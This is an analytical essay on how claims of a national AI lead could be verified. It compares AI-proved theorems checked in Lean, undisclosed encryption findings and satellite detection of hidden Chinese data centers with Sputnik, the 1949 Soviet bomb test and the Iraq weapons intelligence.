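Factoring gets harder much faster than multiplying as numbers get longer. Each extra digit in the smaller factor means about ten times as many candidates to try. But multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes only about n² small steps. For two 300-digit primes, that is about 90,000 steps, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor than trying each prime, but these also become impractical as the numbers grow. In 2020 an international team needed the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core to factor the 250-digit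 number RSA-250.

Factoring a large number is convincing only if someone else chose the number, since anyone can multiply two large primes and then pretend to have factored the result. RSA Laboratories published the number RSA-250 as part of a public challenge and said it had destroyed its record of the factors.

A game against a champion is also easy to check, because the rules determine who won and spectators can follow every move. Secret human help is unlikely to explain a win over the best player in the world, since no human is stronger. Garry Kasparov still suspected human intervention when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess in 1997.

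Proofs used to be slow to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but his team did not finish a computer-checked version until 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs now use Lean, a program from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how they rewrite a proof as code that Lean can verify. Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones.

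A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer accidentally defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept a trivial proof, because every such number is the sum of two odd numbers. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard therefore recommends several tests before trusting AI-written Lean code.

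### The American results of autumn 2026

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error. But Lean code did not guarantee that a paper's main claim was right, since about 38 of 290 Lean files did not state their paper's main theorem, according to Buzzard, quoted in TheHigherGeometer (2026).

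Twelve days later, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Under this conjecture, waves can focus very strongly only for brief moments, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst one. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published everything on October 26, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs"). The announcement also included a quantum physics result that had no Lean proof, so the company had to ask physicists, including a Nobel laureate, to review the argument.

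Also on October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Checking one choice is easy, but there are 2ⁿ choices. The hypothesis said that in the worst case every method needs a time of at least

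2^(δn), for some fixed δ greater than 0

The models found methods that eventually beat this limit however small δ is. OpenAI invited three specialists to lead an outside review, and two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped to propose the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider independently checked what OpenAI's Lean code states. The code covers a slightly slower method than the paper does, but that method is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean proof with its written one. This matters for the written proof, but the Lean proof doesn't depend on the comparison.

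The refutation is theoretically important but has no practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method is no better than trying every choice unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. A minister who read that AI had disproved a central assumption of computer science could easily but wrongly conclude that someone had gained a new capability.

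### One day to check the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to its expected value.

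On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. People had good reasons to be suspicious. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Anthropic's shares had also started trading the day before. Alpöge admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) ("Lean and Mathlib Jointly Confirm That Anthropic Mathematician Alpöge's Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Passes Formal Verification"). He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but withheld a version in ordinary prose because it was too long, at more than 250,000 pages.

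Volunteers settled the question in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Mathematicians had written that version by 2025, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so Alpöge had not picked a convenient statement to prove. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted every step. Claude had written one of the checkers, but that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the others gave the same result.

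In 1957 the CIA took three weeks to reach a tentative view of a Soviet missile test. Alpöge's claim was at least as surprising, and he had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Yet strangers used computers to confirm it overnight.

### Reactions to the proofs

Few people had expected a proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium.

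DeMillo and Lipton (2026) objected to the whole approach in *The Industrialization of Noise*, calling OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that a theorem enters shared knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it. This is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but a government worried about a rival needs to know only whether the proof is right. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the Riemann Hypothesis, still lists it as unsolved. Its rules require formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) ("'AI Conquers Riemann Hypothesis' Gets Lean Math Community Certification").

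The Chinese news sites 科学网 and 虎嗅网 quickly reported, on November 22, that the proof had passed its checks, and explained what mathematicians still had to understand. A formal proof from an American company was therefore credible in China, and one from a Chinese company would presumably be credible in the United States.

### What Chinese laboratories have shown

Chinese laboratories' best-known mathematical results are on problems that people had already solved. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote Lean proofs for most of the problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November DeepSeek announced a model that had solved five of the six. These were good results, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached DeepSeek's score in July.

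A Chinese paper from December 2022 came closer to causing a codebreaking scare. Its authors used a quantum processor with ten quantum bits, or qubits, to help factor a 15-digit number:

261,980,999,226,229 = 15,538,213 × 16,860,433

"Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor", a 2022 paper from China, suggested that 372 qubits might be enough to threaten RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. It reported the factors of a 48-bit number, which anyone could check by multiplying them, but an ordinary laptop can factor a number of that size almost instantly. The paper gave no factors for a real RSA-2048 key, and specialists such as Scott Aaronson rejected its reasoning. If it had included the factors of a 617-digit challenge number, nobody could have dismissed the result by disputing the reasoning.

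### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Governments reacted much more strongly to AI mathematics once it involved encryption. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that outside experts could read the work and judged the attack impractical.

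Two days later, the NSA asked the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies backed the call. The agency wrote that the discoveries, which it did not describe, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose.

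On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the warning referred to their own findings. They said each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

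The public had nothing to check and had to rely on officials. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He also said his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the British prime minister's office also supported the NSA's assessment. These official statements may all rest on one original source.

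Most Americans accepted these statements because they came from American or allied companies and agencies. If a Chinese laboratory and the Chinese security services had issued the same ones, many Americans would have doubted them, as their parents and grandparents doubted the Soviet missile claim of August 1957.

A laboratory that could break RSA keys could prove it without revealing its method by asking a skeptic to choose a key and then publishing the factors. Doing so would also warn everyone to change their encryption. It is unclear whether the December findings are strong enough for such a demonstration.

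### AlphaGo in Seoul and Wuzhen

Many experts had thought computers were years away from beating the best players of Go, a game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles. In May 2017, it won all three games in the Chinese town of Wuzhen against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player ranked first in the world. Chinese authorities blocked live video of the match.

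The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called the AlphaGo matches China's Sputnik moment in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He wrote that more than 280 million people in China watched the Seoul match and that the country caught an "AI fever" afterwards. In July 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo, the State Council issued a national AI plan. Its goals were for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

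Other evidence supports a link between the matches and the plan. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in July 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. They compared it to Sputnik and thought it had opened the way for more funding. The researcher Elsa Kania found that Chinese military strategists had studied the Seoul match to see what it might mean for command in war.

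The dates make a simple version of Lee's story doubtful, though. Six weeks is too short to write a national plan and get it through the Chinese bureaucracy, so the Wuzhen match cannot have started the process. Chinese interest in AI policy also predates the Seoul match. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015, and the government's "Internet Plus" policy listed AI as a priority that July. The Obama administration's AI reports of October 2016 probably encouraged Chinese planners as well. Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, also had some incentive to tell a dramatic story. The Seoul match most likely added urgency and money to a policy that was already under way.

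AlphaGo nevertheless met the conditions that made Sputnik hard to deny better than DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3 did. Millions of people could follow it, Ke Jie could test it himself, and it was clearly DeepMind's own work. Its connection to military power was its weakest point, because it could only play Go, but Chinese strategists made that connection by treating the game as a model of war.

### The limits of a single feat

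Few laypeople can understand the Riemann hypothesis, let alone 17 million lines of code. In theory anyone can run the checkers, but almost everyone will take an expert's word for the result. Even mathematicians do this. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Benjamin Friedman, a researcher in Montreal, calls believing a theorem because Lean has verified it "basically an appeal to authority." At least that authority isn't limited to one country, because experts in rival countries can run the same checks. A Chinese proof would probably convince American mathematicians within days, but it might not alarm anyone outside universities unless it affected something familiar, such as bank security.

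A brilliant theorem is also weak evidence of a general lead. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. As with leaderboards, there are enough open problems that a country that is behind can still be the first to solve some. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 and solved 372, by the count of Leech and colleagues, which left more than 3,600. A weaker Chinese model that solved 1% of those would still be the first to solve about 36 problems. Solving a problem that American companies had publicly tried and failed to solve would be more impressive, but the effect might not last. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at almost the same time, so a Chinese laboratory that had done it a week earlier would have been ahead only briefly.

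It can also be hard to tell how much of a result is the machine's work. Alpöge says that he guided the search for the Riemann proof and that Claude supplied a crucial idea late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't show who thought of it. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of its October proofs. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, wrote without AI. If it is right, people could have solved the problem unaided. A Chinese laboratory that announced a famous proof would face the same questions. Americans who did not want to believe in a Chinese lead could accept the theorem but credit China's mathematicians instead of its AI.

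## The discovery of a secret Chinese program

A Chinese developer that took the lead would not have to release a model or publish a proof. If it did neither, Americans might learn of the lead only if their own government or a journalist discovered it. The U.S. government detected the first Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949, eight years before Sputnik. A hidden AI project would be harder to judge than a bomb, because foreigners would most likely find its buildings and chips, which reveal little about how good its models are.

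### How the United States detected the Soviet bomb

In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the future defense secretary, James Forrestal, that nobody was watching for Soviet atomic tests. Forrestal was incredulous, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Intelligence officials saw three possible ways to detect a distant explosion: ground tremors, sound, and radioactive debris. Burr (2009) recounts that the Air Force took on the job that September and was routinely flying planes with special filters by the spring of 1949.

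The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, in Kazakhstan. On September 3 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactive traces on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert; earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111. On September 9 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a carefully worded report of "abnormal" radioactivity over the North Pacific. According to Burr, Hillenkoetter's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, but he was not certain.

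More planes collected samples, which government scientists and a private company called Tracerlab analyzed. The British found debris in the air north of Scotland, and the US Navy found it in rainwater in Alaska and Washington, D.C. By September 20, a panel that included Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer had reviewed the evidence and supported the Air Force's conclusion that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. The same day, a CIA office that had paid little attention to scientific intelligence repeated its estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

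Truman was slow to accept the news, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. On September 23, 1949, he announced that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. He added that the United States had always expected other nations to develop atomic energy, but he did not explain how the government knew about the explosion (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949).

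In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead and asked for a review of American strategy. The review produced NSC-68, an April 1950 report that called for massive military spending. Burr considers the Soviet test one of several reasons for the report. Truman approved its program only after North Korea invaded South Korea that June.

### What set 1949 apart from Sputnik

The Soviet government announced Sputnik and told listeners which frequencies to tune to. It kept its 1949 atomic test secret because it did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons program, and it did not know that the Americans could detect a test. The American government therefore decided what the public would learn and when. It announced the test 20 days after first finding radioactivity on a filter, and the public had nothing to listen to or look at.

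People had to take Truman's word that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, but he had little reason to invent the story, since it meant admitting that the American monopoly had ended almost four years before the CIA's most probable date. Even after his announcement, the Soviet government did not acknowledge the test. But it tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947, which gave people little reason to doubt him.

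The Soviet Union was still behind in 1949. It had successfully tested one bomb, a near copy of an American design, and spies had saved it a year or two. In October a senator asked Hillenkoetter how the Soviets could have found the best method without help, and the arrest of the physicist Klaus Fuchs a few months later partly answered the question. Suspicions of copying calmed Washington much less in 1949 than they did after Kimi K3, probably because a copied atomic bomb is as dangerous as an original one.

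The debris showed that a bomb had worked and that it had used plutonium, but not how many more bombs the Soviet Union had. Two weeks after Truman's announcement, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States. Even by the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons.

### How much power a hidden cluster would need

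Training an AI model does not scatter anything into the atmosphere. An intelligence agency would have to look for the computers, and one of the best clues is the electricity they use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two formulas for estimating it:

computer power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

total power = computer power × 1.2 to 1.4

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and the second formula adds cooling and other losses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate:

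100,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.14 ≈ 148 MW

148 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 178 to 207 MW

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) reach almost the same figure for the computers, about 150 megawatts, of which the chips use only 70. The largest aircraft carrier reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government could power a cluster of this size without the public grid.

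But 100,000 H100s are no longer enough to match the biggest American sites. The computers at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, draw about 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Matching Colossus 2 with the same Huawei chips would take about 2,400 megawatts (170 / 0.07) before cooling. A project could spread that load over several sites, but it would then have more sites to hide.

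### What satellites can see

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how visible data centers of different sizes are, measuring size by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Visible to satellites |
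|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Unlikely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a small building | Yes, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Much more of the same equipment | Yes, and hard to hide |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one analysis of satellite images, in which a computer program found every data center above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

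Horinger shows what outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the project from the first land clearing in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because spinning cooling fans had left colored blurs in a satellite image. Later it looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 it estimated that three working buildings had the computing power of 81,000 H100s and had cost $6.4 billion.

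Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Horinger's 170 megawatts could easily be 120 or 240. The group once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because it had misidentified the type of cooling. But satellite images do not depend on the owner's honesty. In case studies of sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that the images did not match companies' announcements.

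Construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony, and nobody tried to hide it. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

A government that wanted to hide a data center could put it underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. The data center would still give off heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding it. The sea would absorb the heat well, and Teague and colleagues doubt that thermal cameras would find a working underwater site except in calm, shallow water. But few shipyards can build the pressure vessels and few ships can lay the power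 cables, so foreign governments could watch those shipyards and ships.

Repairs would be an even bigger problem underwater. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, unexpected interruptions stopped the work 419 times, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would be more likely to choose an underground or disguised site on land, where technicians can reach the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out.

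### What purchases, people and silence reveal

Chip sales limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Customs records can help trace imported chips but not chips that Huawei makes and uses inside China.

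Purchases of other equipment are weaker evidence. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, waits for Chinese-made generators and transformers will lengthen mysteriously, a sign that China is diverting them to its own projects. But ordinary demand from data centers could cause the same delays, so longer waits would be little evidence of a secret program.

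Even confirming that a data center exists doesn't show what its owner uses it for. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and people familiar with the plan said it would use them to answer users' requests, not to train models. A satellite image would look much the same either way. A large computer proves that someone has invested billions of dollars, but not that the resulting model is better than Anthropic's, and a developer with better methods might need a smaller computer.

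The people involved in a secret program know more about it, and any of them might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data center needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, but think their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A technician who defected could confirm that a cluster existed, but only someone close to the models could describe what they do, and that person might exaggerate.

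Scientists can also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* tracked Chinese work on general AI through open sources, which is possible only while researchers publish. But a halt in publishing would be a less reliable clue today, because companies also stop publishing to protect their products. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models proprietary, and state secrecy is only one possible reason.

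Leaked documents can be more specific. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing resources and Huawei's systems in detail. Analysts still had to work out whether the technical claims were plausible. A stolen copy of a model's weights would be much better evidence, because American testers could run the model. It would be the closest equivalent to the radioactive debris that air filters collected in 1949 after the first Soviet atomic test.

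### The secret chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

The closest recent case to the discovery of a secret Chinese AI program involved chipmaking machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025.

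Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said that former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines, partly with components from older models bought secondhand. One recruit received an identity card with a false name and then recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts while cameras filmed their desks. Huawei coordinated companies and institutes with thousands of engineers and isolated its own teams so that few employees knew the scope of the work.

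The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 would be years earlier than many analysts had expected. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

ASML's shares fell 5.6% in New York on the day of the story, according to Ad Hoc News' *China's EUV Prototype Rattles Confidence in ASML's Market Dominance* (2025). Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reported that a prominent China watcher had suggested the Dutch authorities allowed a "massive security failure." Engineers and specialists were calmer. Van Gerven wrote in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?* (2025) that hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they tried,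 and that Reuters had given no details of the optics and other parts a working machine needs. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) described the prototype as a light source, a difficult first step.

Both sides could accept everything Reuters reported and still disagree about what it meant, because outsiders could not inspect the machine to measure the power of its light or the quality of its mirrors. Suspicion outlasted the fall in ASML's shares. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was worried that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied ever shipping one there (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

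The Shenzhen project shows that China can run a secret program with thousands of engineers for years before it becomes public. It is weaker evidence that China could hide a lead, since the project was trying to copy a machine that ASML had been selling for years.

### Whether China has enough computing power to lead in secret

The main argument against a secret Chinese lead is that China has far less computing power than the United States. Anthropic points out that developers need chips to train models, serve customers and run experiments that lead to better methods. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also make chips, so the full American advantage is larger. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, but executives at Chinese AI companies also name the chip shortage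 as a main constraint.

Memory is one reason Huawei is so far behind. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei can use, and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be

1 / (11 × 9) ≈ 1% of Nvidia's

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

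These figures don't include American chips that Chinese developers use abroad or smuggle into China. Stan reported that the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million exported H200s, an older Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale have run into conflicting rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Chinese buyers may use their H200s only inside China, but the Chinese government has told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Chips rented abroad are also poorly suited to a secret project, because the data center's foreign owner knows who the customer is.

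A stronger reply is that better methods could make up for having fewer chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both done more with fewer chips than American companies expected. Anthropic answers that finding better methods also takes a lot of computing, so the country with more chips should find more of those methods. That is probably true on average, but a smaller group could still make a single important discovery. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that China was unlikely to surpass the United States in any lasting way by 2030, but that its models might do better at times or in some sectors.

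Chinese-made chips may help more in the long run. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China treats the claim as untested. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. The machine in Shenzhen could ease the shortage of advanced chips, but probably not before 2030.

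National totals can also mislead, because American companies split their chips among rival projects and use many of them to serve customers, while a Chinese state project could devote all its chips to one model. But by Epoch AI's figures, the American site Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's data attribute 1.12 million chips to China, which would fall slightly short of that one site even if every chip matched an H100. If the government took over a large share of them, customers of Alibaba and DeepSeek would soon notice.

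Estimates of China's total computing power are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are. Public estimates would also miss a hidden stockpile of chips. A secret Chinese lead in AI overall still looks unlikely for the next few years, but a secret lead in one area, such as finding software flaws, would take less computing power and is harder to rule out.

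### Why secret evidence persuades fewer people

If American intelligence found a Chinese project that was ahead, officials would have to convince people without revealing how they knew. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of national intelligence, which is "harder for third parties to verify" than evidence everyone can examine.

Iraq is the best-known example of false intelligence about a secret weapons program. On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations and showed drawings of mobile biological laboratories as well as satellite photographs. The drawings were based mainly on the claims of an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. A presidential commission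 concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons. In 2011, Curveball admitted that he had made up his story.

Powell's photographs were genuine, but viewers had to rely on American officials to explain what the trucks and bunkers were for. Nine days later the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that the activity at one of the sites could have been routine. Similarly, a photograph of a Chinese data center would show the cooling towers, but viewers would have to rely on officials to explain what the models inside could do.

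Powell also said that four sources had described the mobile laboratories, but the case depended mostly on one of them, Curveball, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled another a fabricator. In 1949, by contrast, the Air Force, the Navy and the British each collected physical samples that their own scientists could test.

Americans would also ask who benefited from the claim. A report of a secret Chinese lead could help AI companies that want lighter regulation and intelligence agencies that want larger budgets. Officials could answer some of these doubts by giving independent testers a stolen copy of the Chinese model. But the Chinese government would then learn that its security had failed, and the agency that had obtained the copy would probably want to keep it secret. In 1949, Truman's government tried to protect its methods by not explaining how it had detected the Soviet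 bomb, but the Soviet Union soon found out from its spies in the British Embassy.

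## Military and cyber demonstrations

Unlike a leaderboard result or a theorem, a weapons test has direct military importance, and rivals can often detect it even if nobody announces it. In 2021 a Chinese missile test led the highest-ranking American officer to compare it to Sputnik. Radar can follow the rocket and glider used in that test, but most of what AI adds to a weapon is software that outsiders can't see.

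### The hypersonic test of 2021

On July 27, 2021, China launched a rocket carrying a hypersonic glide vehicle, an unpowered craft that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. The vehicle circled the globe through low-orbit space before gliding down and missing its target by about two dozen miles. Cyprus Mail's *China surprises U.S. with hypersonic missile test, FT reports* (2021) attributes this account to the *Financial Times*, which cited five unnamed sources and reported that the test had surprised American intelligence.

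The newspaper published its story, which cited anonymous officials, on October 16, 81 days after the test. The US defense secretary declined to comment on it. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) reports that China's Foreign Ministry denied the account, saying the launch had been a routine test of a reusable space vehicle.

The flight path worried the Pentagon because American early-warning radars are concentrated in the Arctic, and a weapon that goes partway around the Earth can arrive from the south. According to The Cipher Brief's *Hypersonics and the New Nuclear Space Race*, both superpowers looked at such weapons in the late 1960s, and the United States decided they were not worth pursuing. The Soviet Union deployed a version, and China later added a glider that could maneuver after leaving orbit.

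General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the Pentagon's first official confirmation of the test on October 27. He had seen the term "Sputnik moment" in the newspapers and said he did not know if the test was quite that, "but I think it's very close to that" (quoted by Janes). The headline of Axios' *Top general* (2021) included "very close" but not his doubt. A week later Milley said the test was not a true Sputnik moment, because the satellite was completely new in 1957, while the United States had worked on hypersonic missiles for years (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*). He was more concerned about the test as one of many Chinese military advances over four decades.

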